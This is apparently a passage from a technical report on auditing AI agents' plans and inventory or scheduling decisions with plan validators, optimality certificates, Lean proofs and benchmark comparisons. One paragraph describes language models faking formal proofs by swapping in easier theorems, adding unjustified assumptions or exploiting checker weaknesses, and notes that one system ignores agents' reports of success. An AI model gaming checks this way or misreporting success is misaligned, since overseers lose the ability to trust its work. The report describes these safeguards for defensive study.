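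A certificate can also expose errors that two programs share, which a comparison between them would miss. If the agent and the reference both misapply the same rule, a checker that applies it correctly will reject both answers. The checker can contain the same mistake, but it is usually short enough for people to inspect or prove correct. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, though for many problems nobody had yet found a suitable certificate.

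### Validating a plan step by step

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. Researchers usually describe such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines what each action requires and changes, and a task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

In an example from *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Bob has to tighten two nuts at a gate. He starts at a shed and follows a one-way path through two locations, each with one spanner. Each spanner works only once. One plan has seven actions: Bob walks to the first location, picks up the spanner, walks to the second, picks up the other spanner, walks to the gate, and tightens the two nuts one at a time.

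VAL, a plan validator that Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe, checks such a plan by simulating it:

1. It starts with the list of facts that are true at the beginning.
2. It checks that the next action's requirements are on the list. To pick up the first spanner, Bob must be where the spanner is.
3. It removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those it makes true. The spanner is now in Bob's hands and no longer on the ground.
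4. It repeats this for every action, then checks that the goal is among the final facts.

If Bob leaves the first spanner behind, every action works except the last, because he has no usable spanner for the second nut. VAL can report the failed action and suggest a repair. Its developers built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans, and later used it in a space project where people wrote the plans.

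Plans from language models can contain the same kind of error. In *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), models had to guide a simulated agent to a red ball without unlocking a green door, and the agent also had to move a purple box to another room. The shortest valid plan has 14 actions. OpenAI's o3 began by picking up the box when the agent wasn't facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down while the agent was facing a door, and DeepSeek's R1 never moved the box. These models are old now, but someone skimming their plans could easily have missed the mistakes.

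LEXICON's checker compares the length of each valid plan with a known optimum. Before validating a plan, it also replaces any misnamed action with the closest permitted one. This substitution may be reasonable in a benchmark, but an auditor should validate the exact actions that the agent will carry out.

Plans for equipment also need to be checked during each action, because a battery can run down partway through. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition, t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, that must hold from time 0 to time 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1. A validator that checked only the two ends would wrongly accept the plan, so VAL checks for times when the expression crosses zero.

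The validator may itself have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that the optimisations that make VAL fast can also make it hard to tell whether its code follows PDDL's rules. They wrote a validator and used a proof-checking program to confirm that it is correct.

### Proving that a plan is the shortest

VAL can confirm that Bob's seven actions work, but not that six wouldn't be enough. For this domain, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give a lower bound on the number of actions remaining:

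remaining actions ≥ loose nuts + spanners still to collect + steps to the gate

At the start, the bound is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the seven-action plan is the shortest. If an agent's plan takes nine actions, the auditor knows without running a planner that at most two are unnecessary.

To rely on the bound, the auditor needs a proof that it holds for every possible plan. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a proof into three parts. For Bob, the proof must show that the number of actions taken so far plus the bound on those remaining never falls below seven. The sum starts at 0 + 7. Each action adds one to the first number and lowers the second by at most one, so the sum never falls. When both nuts are tight, no actions remain, so Bob must have taken at least seven.

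Dold and colleagues write these arguments as inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1, and an existing program, VeriPB, checks them. Separately, VAL or a similar tool checks that the plan works and calculates its cost. The method doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so in principle an LLM could supply the plan and a conventional planner could supply the proof.

Similar certificates can prove that a goal is impossible. If Bob has walked past the first spanner, he can't go back for it, so he can collect only one spanner for two nuts and no plan exists. These certificates are useful when an agent reports that it can't do a task, because there is no plan for VAL to check.

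Organisers of planning competitions used to establish the lowest possible plan costs with specialised solvers or pencil-and-paper arguments. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, modified a general planner to write optimality proofs itself. Depending on the search method, it produced proofs for 82% or 88% of the tasks that the unmodified planner could solve, and took about ten times as long. A separate program checked 86% and 98% of those proofs within its limits and found no errors.

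The length of an optimality proof depends heavily on the argument it uses. Mugdan and colleagues describe a task in which each light has its own switch. One of their methods proves that a plan is optimal by searching for a better one and finding none. With 20 lights, this search would have to explore more than a million states. A much shorter proof is that each switch turns on only one light, so turning on 20 lights takes at least 20 actions.

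### Proofs from language models

Language models can now find many of these short arguments. LeanPlan uses a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a heuristic, a function that estimates how many more actions are needed to reach the goal from any state of a domain. The heuristic doesn't choose actions itself. A*, a standard search algorithm, uses it to search for a plan and is certain to find a shortest one if the heuristic never overestimates.

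The agent also has to prove that its estimate never exceeds the true cost of reaching the goal. It writes the proof in Lean, a programming language with a small program, the kernel, that checks every step. The proof has to establish that the estimate is zero whenever the goal is met and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Each proof covers a whole domain, including tasks far larger than those the agent practised on, so Pereira and colleagues need only one per domain.

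The agent succeeded in all 13 domains tested, averaging about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. With five minutes of computing time per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, solved 272. Much of LeanPlan's advantage came from Bob's domain, where its function detects states with too few spanners left. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five of the other domains.

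Stein and colleagues had the same model write programs that produce a plan for any task in a domain. In Bob's domain, one strategy is to collect every spanner on the way and then tighten the nuts. They supplied a strategy for each domain and the conditions that define a legitimate task. The model had to turn the strategy into a program and prove that the program's plans always work. It succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. In seven of those, it could write the whole proof at once, while in the other five it had to sketch the proof first and then fill in the steps.

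In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every easy and medium test task, but the model couldn't prove that it would always work. An auditor therefore has good evidence for the program on tasks like those but no guarantee for others. Even a complete proof of this kind shows only that the plans are valid. If Bob passed five spanners on his way to two nuts, the strategy would make him pick up three he didn't need.

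Both teams had to guard against false proofs. A model can replace the theorem with an easier one, add an unjustified assumption, or exploit a weakness in the software around the kernel. Stein and colleagues check that the final file contains the exact theorem and relies only on Lean's standard axioms, then rebuild it from scratch. LeanPlan ignores the agent's report of success and rejects files with new axioms or commands that skip a proof.

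Language models have also helped check the theory behind the certificates. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* translates the paper by Dold and colleagues into Isabelle, another proof-checking system. Its author guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the first part, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help.

### LLM-Modulo: models propose and checkers decide

An agent's ordinary plans can be checked in a similar way without a general proof. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, but were valuable as "approximate knowledge sources". According to Pereira and colleagues, the best models now rival classical planners, but their plans still need external validation.

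Kambhampati and colleagues call their design a "Generate-Test-Critique loop". The LLM proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as VAL, check whether the plan is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and may themselves be LLMs. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which can range from a request to try again to a full list of errors and suggested fixes. The loop ends when at least all the hard critics accept the plan.

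People contribute outside this loop. Experts help write the formal description once for each domain, and users clarify what they want once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it takes too much of their time and they may unwittingly lead the model to the answer.

In this design, the soundness of the plans depends only on the hard critics. The model affects whether the loop finds a plan at all. In early tests on stacking blocks, feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, the rate reached only about 10%. Every plan the loop returned had still passed VAL, so the weaker performance reduced the number of plans without making them less sound. A company that uses such a loop needs a fallback for when no plan passes, such as a classical planner.

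The critics also check only what somebody has specified. VAL will accept a plan in which Bob picks up three extra spanners. If the company cares about cost, it needs a critic that compares the plan's cost with a lower bound.

### The formal problem and the real one

All these methods check a decision against a formal description, and the description may be wrong. In one set-up in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a map of a box-pushing puzzle and writes the task in PDDL. A parser checks that the task is well formed, and a planner solves it. If the model described a corridor of 29 squares when the map showed 30, the parser could accept the description and the planner could return the shortest plan for a corridor of the wrong length.

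Software can catch mistakes that make a description contradict itself. LeanPlan tests each task against the assumptions of its proof before using its function. These tests exposed an error in a competition benchmark, which marked a tile as clear while a robot was on it, so a second robot could have moved onto it. The organisers have since corrected the error.

No such test can catch a description that is consistent but false. If parcel B weighs 6 instead of its listed weight, the agent's load weighs 11 and the van can't legally carry it, but the proof of the 96 ceiling is still correct for the listed weights. Someone would have to weigh the parcel to find the error.

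## Tests on fully specified planning, scheduling and operations problems

When an agent and an algorithm both receive a complete and correct description of a problem, the agent has no extra information, such as an email about a promotion, that could explain a different answer. If its answer does differ from the algorithm's, the agent has found a better solution, made a mistake, pursued a different objective or produced its answer by chance. An auditor can score both answers by the same rule to see which is better.

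Until 2025, the algorithms usually outscored language models on such tests by a wide margin, so an auditor could treat an algorithm's score as roughly the best anyone could expect. The strongest models of 2026 exceed that score on many problems. How this affects an audit depends on which algorithm the researchers chose, how long they ran it, and whether anyone knows the true optimum.

### Planning with 360 new tasks

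In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition to test language models. They later tested models released in 2026 as well. Because the tasks are new, the models are less likely to have been trained on the answers. The tasks are also much larger than those in earlier tests. A widely used set of block-stacking problems has at most five blocks, while some of these tasks have 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

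Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, and had to write the whole plan without tools. The validator VAL checked each plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The classical planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

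Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as the planner LAMA, which solved 204. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, had solved 0 and 20.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
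| Childsnack | 23 | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 253 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini solved every task in Spanner, where Bob collects spanners on a one-way path, and all but one in Childsnack. Plans in these domains repeat the same few actions many times. But Gemini missed nine tasks in Miconic, where all three planners solved every task, and in Rovers it solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. An auditor who knew only the totals would expect Gemini to do slightly better than the planner in every domain.

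The totals also depend on how many planners are used. Running all three on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245, because in each domain the three together solve at least as many as the best one alone. A single planner might also solve more tasks with more than 8 GiB of memory.

The last column comes from a version in which Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the problem. The renaming is also a metamorphic test, since a valid plan stays valid when the names change. Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 6%, while GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152 and DeepSeek's R1 from 157 to 93. The wording of a problem therefore often caused GPT-5 and R1 to fail.

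Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains, including Sokoban, which it identified from the pushing of boxes on a grid. It never recognised the other four. Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the domains were disguised. This suggests that its success did not depend on remembering the domains, because the loss should then have been much larger in the group it did not recognise.

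The planners used far less computing than the language models. They ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about one disguised task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, and 65,536 tokens would cost about $2.60 at that rate. A haulage company could pay that for a day's delivery plan, but not for a check repeated every few seconds.

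These results concern plans that only need to reach the goal. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be provably the shortest. LeanPlan, described in the previous section, has since made that contrast less clear, because it uses a standard search algorithm with proven estimates that came from a language model.

### Measuring plans against a formula

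Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at the length of plans in Blocksworld, where an agent moves labelled blocks between towers one at a time. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most of their problems, the agent has to dig certain target blocks out of separate towers and stack them in a given order. The lowest target already stands on the table and stays there. Moving any block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, so the shortest plan has

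actions = 2 × (number of blocks lying on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

With three targets that have five, two and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 24 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues also ran LAMA, a planner built to find a valid plan quickly, even if a shorter one exists. With about 25 or more targets, it either failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans. A planner like this is a poor reference for judging plan length. If the shortest plan takes 100 actions, LAMA's takes 150 and the agent's takes 130, the agent looks 13% better than the reference even though its plan is 30 actions longer than necessary.

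The other planner in the experiment uses A* search, as LeanPlan does, and returns only optimal plans. Bohnet and colleagues gave it 60 seconds per problem, compared with the 30 minutes Corrêa and colleagues had allowed their planners, and it solved none. More time might have produced optimal plans for the smaller problems, but in this experiment only the formula provided information about the quality of Gemini's plans.

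Measured this way, Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 targets. When Bohnet and colleagues increased the number of targets and towers together, Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and an optimal one for 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were exactly optimal. That share is lower than their description suggests, since they write that the valid plans stay on the optimal line until the model begins to fail.

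A short program would have solved every one of these problems. Working from the bottom of the new tower upwards, it would move the blocks on top of each target to the table and then put the target in place. This takes exactly the number of actions given by the formula. Gemini therefore beat two general-purpose planners on a problem that a few lines of specialised code solve perfectly, and an auditor who knew about that code would judge Gemini's record quite differently.

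The short procedure works because each tower contains only one target. In another version, each tower held two targets, and Gemini's valid plans became 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think the model resorted to a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

For example, suppose block C stands on the table next to a tower with A on top, X in the middle and B at the bottom. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, then A, then B. The best plan moves A straight onto C, puts X on the table and places B on A, which takes six actions. An agent that first clears everything above B puts A on the table and must pick it up again later, so it needs eight actions, a third more. If each tower held only one target block, clearing first would add no actions, because no target would be in the way of another.

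Gemini also solved about 58% of the two-target problems, so a validator would have shown no difference between the two versions. However, Gemini solved only 10% of the two-target problems optimally.

### Inventory, queues and product ranges

Planning problems have a known starting state and predictable actions, but many business decisions also depend on uncertain quantities, such as how many customers will come. Baek (August 2026) tested four language models on 34 inventory problems, 13 queueing problems and 3,393 assortment problems. In a queueing problem, a decision-maker repeatedly assigns a few servers, such as machines in a factory, to lines of waiting jobs. In an assortment problem, a shop chooses which products to offer, knowing that a customer who doesn't find one product may buy another or leave. The prompts stated every parameter exactly, including the distribution of demand.

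Baek used the models in two ways. At level 1, a model receives one problem with all its numbers and returns a solution. For inventory and queueing, the solution is a policy written as code, which gives an order or an assignment in every situation. At level 2, the set-up described earlier, the model sees only a description of a class of problems and the ranges of their parameters, and writes one program for all of them. In most cases, the model could run Python for up to an hour while it worked, without commercial solvers, and the code it returned could not call a language model. The prompts didn't name any methods.

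A shop agent that decides afresh each morning works at a third level, which Baek calls level 0 and did not test.

The next table gives the results of the strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. The gain is the average reduction in cost, or increase in revenue, compared with the best earlier method on each problem.

| Class of problem | Best earlier methods | Problems | Gain, level 1 | Gain, level 2 |
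|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, fixed delivery time | exact optimum or tuned rules | 19 | 1.32% | 1.27% |
| Inventory, random delivery time | tuned rule | 7 | 1.55% | 0.60% |
| Inventory, two suppliers | exact optimum | 6 | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| Inventory, warehouse and stores | tuned rule | 2 | 22.78% | 11.21% |
| Queues, two small layouts | exact optimum | 7 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Queues, re-entrant lines | policy learned for each network | 6 | 5.50% | 5.00% |
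| Assortments, three customer models | exact solvers and heuristics | 3,393 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Baek ran level 1 on 156 of the assortment problems. The comparison favours the older methods in every class because Baek picked the best one for each problem after seeing the results.

A gain of zero against an exact optimum is the best possible score. The model improved on the reference only where nobody had computed the optimum and the reference was a heuristic or a learned policy. An auditor who finds that an agent has beaten a reference therefore also learns that the reference was not optimal.

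Some simulated costs were up to 0.05% below the exact optimum. No policy can actually beat the optimum, and the differences are small enough to be simulation noise. Baek counted differences within 0.1% as ties. An auditor needs a similar tolerance to avoid reporting impossible improvements.

The four models were released within eight months, and the newest was far better than the oldest. On the six inventory problems with a known optimum, the level-2 program from gpt-5.1 (November 2025) produced costs 30% to 79% above the optimum. The excess was 1.7% to 3.3% for gpt-5.4 (March 2026) and at most 0.14% for gpt-5.6-sol (July 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) also came within 0.1% of the optimum on all six. Year-old results on language model performance would therefore be a badly outdated basis for choosing an audit's reference.

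#### An ordering rule that people can read

The program for inventory with fixed delivery times, where customers leave if the shelf is empty, contains a rule that a manager could follow.

Suppose a shop sells about 5 units of a product a day, and an order placed today will arrive on day 3. If the shop has 13 units on the shelf and none on the way, it will have 3 left after two days. If it has 3 units on the shelf and 10 more arriving on day 2, it sells 3 on day 1 and loses two sales, then sells 5 of the new units on day 2 and has 5 left. Stock on hand and on order totals 13 in both cases, so a base-stock policy orders the same amount. But the shop should order less in the second case, because it will have 2 more units when the new order arrives.

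The model's rule follows the stock day by day in this way and allows for random demand:

order = min{limit, (T − m − γ√v)⁺}

Here m is the expected stock just before the new order arrives, v is the variance of that stock, and T is a target. The limit is the largest order the problem permits. The program chooses T and γ by trying many values in simulation. In Baek's later tests, the best γ was always negative, so the rule orders a little extra when the future stock is more uncertain. With a target of 10, an expected stock of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a γ of −0.5, it orders 6 units instead of 5.

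Because the rule is readable, Baek could work out where its advantage came from. Without the last term, the rule is projected inventory-level control, a published policy that the earlier comparison had left out. Baek tuned both versions on all 19 problems and tested them on the same simulated demand. The extra term lowered costs on every problem, by 0.45% on average. The whole program had beaten the older methods by 1.27% on average, so the published policy probably accounts for more of that gain than the model's addition does.

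The queueing program had a similar history. In a re-entrant line, jobs return to the same station several times, and each station must choose which of its queues to serve. Under a classical rule called maximum pressure, the station multiplies its speed of service for each queue by the difference in length between that queue and the one it feeds, then serves the queue with the highest result. The model's version adds weights and bonuses to the queues and tunes them by simulation. On the longest line, with seven stations, such tuning cut the cost to 23.5% of the basic rule's. But weighted versions of maximum pressure published in 2005 performed just as well after the same tuning.

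An auditor who used the basic, untuned rule as a reference would have credited the agent with a saving of more than three-quarters. A twenty-year-old method with suitable settings would have achieved nearly all of that saving. Before concluding that an agent has outperformed the classical algorithms, an auditor has to tune them and look for versions that the textbook doesn't mention.

#### A class that was too broad

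At level 2, the results depended on how Baek described the problem. Given a separate description for each layout of queues, gpt-5.6-sol returned programs that solved the small cases almost exactly. When Baek then gave it a single description covering all networks with up to 7 servers and 21 queues, the model returned a general rule that scores queues by their importance and the pressure between them.

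On re-entrant lines, the general program's costs ranged from 3% below those of the learned policies to about 10% above. Its costs were between 3% and 83% above the optimum on the six networks with three queues, and 98% above it on the one with two queues. Good decisions in these small networks depend on thresholds specific to the layout, such as how long one queue must be before a server switches to it, and the general program could not represent these thresholds.

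The same model had solved the same small networks with the narrower descriptions, so the cause was not a lack of ability. Someone reading the code would not have found an obvious mistake, because the rule resembles sensible methods from the literature. The weakness showed up on the seven networks with a known optimum, while the program looked competitive on the larger ones.

#### Benchmarks that turned out to be easy

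Published problems can also be easier than they look. The largest groups of assortment problems came from a benchmark designed to be hard for standard heuristics. Baek found that in all 628 problems of one group, the products fell into two types based on customers' tastes. Anyone who notices this can sort each type by price and try every combination of how many products to take from each. Three of the four models wrote programs that found the optimum every time, although the prompt did not include any information about the two types.

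Baek generated new problems without this shortcut, and the programs again matched the comparison method. But a simple greedy search matched it too, so these problems weren't hard either. The inventory check, which used new demand levels, costs and delivery times, was more demanding. gpt-5.6-sol's programs beat the best tuned rule on every problem, while Claude Fable 5's program beat it on only 13 of the 30 problems with fixed delivery times. gpt-5.6-sol's results make it unlikely that the model had simply memorised published answers, though its programs clearly draw on published methods. Baek notes that nobody can test a model trained without that literature.

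### Problems that solvers had left open

The strongest claim against the classical algorithms concerns mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of parcels in a van. MIPLIB, a public library of these problems, classes a problem as easy if an off-the-shelf solver can solve it within an hour on a standard desktop computer, hard if it has taken longer runs or special methods, and open if nobody has reported a solution with proof.

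On 23 November 2026, Rybin reported in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* on giving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ten open problems from MIPLIB and others from three more libraries. A single agent worked on each problem, for 30 minutes on average. It had instructions to design a specialised algorithm and use it to find and prove the best possible upper and lower bounds. The agent completely solved all ten problems selected from one of the other libraries, which contains semidefinite programs, a generalisation of linear programs.

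Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results that Rybin reported for five of the MIPLIB problems:

| Problem | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | 11 minutes | proved an optimum |
| bppc6-06 | 20 minutes | proved an optimum |
| bab3 | 34 minutes | proved an optimum |
| momentum3 | 150 minutes | better solution and tighter bound |
| comp12-2idx | 150 minutes | no improvement |

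In December 2019, the commercial solver Gurobi found a solution to the packing problem bppc6-06 with a value of 208, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. Rybin reports that the agent proved 208 to be the best possible value. If so, Gurobi had found an optimal solution nearly seven years earlier, and its remaining gap came entirely from a loose bound. MIPLIB still listed the problem as open three days after Rybin's report, so an auditor who consults such a library should also look for newer results.

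According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. A single agent is now enough, which matters for an audit because a small company could afford it.

Rybin's conclusion that the agent outperforms all software designed by people is broader than the experiment supports. Rybin selected problems that existing solvers had failed to finish, which excluded the many problems that they solve to proven optimality in seconds or minutes. The agent could also search the internet, and in a few cases the literature already contained the optimal solution. Its answers relied on classical methods, combining specialised heuristics, tree searches and proofs with open-source linear programming solvers. The agent could spend half an hour writing an algorithm for a single problem, whereas a general solver has to handle any problem it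 is given.

Conventional methods still set records on open problems. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open problems for which a local search algorithm, published in 2025, found the best solution known at the time. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude that repeatedly rewrote its own solver and broke a mathematical record from 2011. Anyone can check the agent's answer in seconds. Such records are useful as references only until someone beats them, whereas a valid proof of optimality never needs updating.

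In one of Rybin's experiments, the agent had to minimise the training error of an image-recognition network, plus a penalty for large weights. It made progress on this objective, and the network eventually classified every training image correctly. But the network was right on only about 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a normally trained network, and this accuracy fell as the objective improved. The stated objective was not quite what people who train such networks want to optimise. Comparing the agent with a reference algorithm given the same objective would not have revealed this mismatch.

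### Programs written by models as references

If a model can write a better program than the textbook one, an auditor may want to use the model's program as the reference. This takes little time. The query that produced Baek's inventory program took about ten minutes, and the program needs about three seconds to prepare a policy for a new problem. An earlier approach to the same problems trained a neural network for each one. Its designers tried about 250 settings at 24 processor-hours each, about 6,000 hours in total, and the resulting policy was a black box.

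Program quality can vary between repeated queries. Baek asked gpt-5.6-sol for ten programs in each of ten classes. Three of the hundred were defective, all for assortment problems. Most of the others performed almost identically within their class, but for a warehouse supplying several stores, the best and worst differed by 6.8 percentage points. On re-entrant lines, all ten beat the learned policies, by 1.4% to 5.0%. The 5.0% in the main results is therefore at the top of the range, and an auditor who asks for only one program should expect a somewhat smaller improvement.

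Weaker models can fail more seriously. The program that gpt-5.1 wrote for the two-queue network let the queues grow without limit. An auditor who used this program as a reference would have flagged every competent agent.

Baek's experiments suggest how to catch such failures before an audit begins. The auditor should describe the class of problems narrowly, request several programs, and run them on small cases for which dynamic programming, a method that works backwards through all possible situations, gives the exact optimum. The auditor should then compare the program with a tuned textbook rule on larger cases, where no optimum is available, to check that it still works. In the test with the overly broad description, the small cases alone would have justified rejecting the program. Small cases also guard against errors that the reference shares with the agent, because their optimum doesn't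 depend on any model's judgement.

### What a beaten algorithm can still show

An algorithm that is no longer the best can still set a minimum standard for an agent. If the agent's policy costs 8% more than a simple rule on the same simulated demand, it costs at least 8% more than the best possible policy. But an agent's policy that costs 3% less than the rule could still be far from the best possible. A standard that is too easy to meet isn't useful, which is another reason to tune the rule first.

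When there is a proven bound on the optimum, the reference policy can also expose results that are too good to be correct. In Baek's assortment tests, one classical policy earned within 0.1% of a proven upper limit on 911 of 971 problems, and within 0.5% on the rest. An agent that reports 3% more revenue than this policy on the same problem must have broken a constraint, made a calculation error or solved a different problem, because its result exceeds the limit. Language models can write better algorithms than people have, but they can't exceed a valid bound, so this check will still work as models improve.

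Classical planners are also valuable because they fail on different problems than the language model does. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, running Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside the three planners would have solved at least 282 of the 360 tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini alone. A company could try the planners first, since they cost little to run, and call the model only if they find no plan. VAL can check the plan in either case.

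Finally, comparing an agent with a simple rule can reveal that it isn't working under the conditions in which it was tested. When gpt-5.6-sol could run code, it beat the best tuned rule on all six inventory problems with longer delivery times. When Baek took that ability away, five of the six policies it wrote for individual problems cost between 3.5% and 13% more than the rule, although the program it wrote for the whole class of problems still beat the rule on all six. If a company's agent loses access to its tools after a software update, its orders may still look reasonable, but a comparison with the old rule would show that they have become more expensive.

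## Inventory experiments in which the algorithm's assumptions hold or fail

The tests in the previous section gave the agent and the algorithm a complete and correct description of each problem. Shops rarely have one, because demand changes and deliveries go missing while the restocking rule's assumptions stay the same. Baek and colleagues built a benchmark, InventoryBench, in which the assumptions of their restocking rule are true in some cases and false in others. Comparing the results shows when an agent does better by departing from the rule.

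### The cases, the rule and the score

Each of the 1,320 cases follows one product for about 50 periods. The agent starts with no stock and is given five past demand figures, a promised delivery time, the margin on each unit sold and the charge for each unit held over. Customers leave if the product is out of stock, but the agent still learns how many came. A real shop usually wouldn't know that, so forecasting is easier here than in practice.

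In 720 cases, artificial demand follows one of ten patterns, such as stable demand, a sudden rise or a steady decline. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 H&M clothing products, and the model also receives the dates and a description of the product. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the cases and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order takes one, two or three periods or never arrives, and nobody reports the loss. The margin is 1, 4 or 19 times the holding cost, so the critical fractile is 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95.

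The rule is a base-stock policy with a cap on each order:

target = (1 + L) × m + z × √(1 + L) × s

order = min{(target − stock on hand and on order)⁺, m + 1.645 × s}

Here L is the promised delivery time, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all demand observed so far, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the critical fractile. Suppose m is 100, s is 25, the promised delivery time is four periods and the critical fractile is 0.80. The target is then 547 units. If the shop has 380 units on hand or on order, it is 167 short, but the cap limits the order to 141. The cap prevents very large orders after a few busy weeks.

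Baek and colleagues compared four arrangements: the rule alone, the model alone, the model with the rule's recommendation, and the rule with the model's forecasts of demand and delivery time. The model starts afresh each period, except for short notes it wrote in earlier periods.

The score is profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand without leftover stock, with losses counted as zero. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated that even a planner who knew all future demand and deliveries would average 0.87, and 0.69 where orders can disappear. The table gives the average scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model used in the main results.

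| | Immediate delivery | Four-period delay | Some orders lost | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Model with the rule's advice | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.538 |
| Rule with the model's forecasts | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 | 0.501 |

Baek and colleagues report 0.218 in their paper for the rule using the model's forecasts when orders can be lost, but Liu and colleagues recomputed the average from Baek and colleagues' released results and got 0.241.

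### Stable and changing demand

The next table leaves out the cases with lost orders, so its differences come mostly from how each arrangement handles demand.

| Demand | Rule alone | Model alone | Model with advice | Rule with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
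| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.791 |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Regular cycle | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Change in variability | 0.706 | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Clothing sales | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

With stable demand, the rule's forecasting assumption is true and the model's departures from the rule cost money. In one case, demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After periods with 122, 121 and 145 customers, Gemini recorded a rise in demand in its notes and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand of 145 or more should occur by chance about twice in 50 periods. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini kept revising its explanation and later described the return to normal as a cooling of the earlier spike.

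An auditor could easily miss how much the model loses when demand is stable, because the loss varies widely between settings. When delivery was immediate and the critical fractile was 0.95, the rule scored 0.971 and the model 0.966. More than half of the overall gap came from cases with a four-period delivery delay and a critical fractile of 0.50, where the rule scored 0.519 and the model 0.015. When the model saw the rule's recommendation, it recovered about four-fifths of the overall loss.

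The model's judgement was more useful when demand moved in one direction, as in a case where average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16. When 273 customers came in that period, Gemini noted that the figure could be an outlier. After 170 came in the next period, it treated the increase as lasting and planned for about 220. The rule gives all past figures equal weight, so its estimate of the mean was only about 111 at that point and would still have been only about 163 when it placed its last order.

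The rule did much worse after falls in demand than after rises. After a rise, its estimate of the mean is too low, but the jump also raises its estimate of variability, which adds safety stock and partly corrects the error. After a fall, its estimates of the mean and the variability are both too high, and both errors make the shop order too much.

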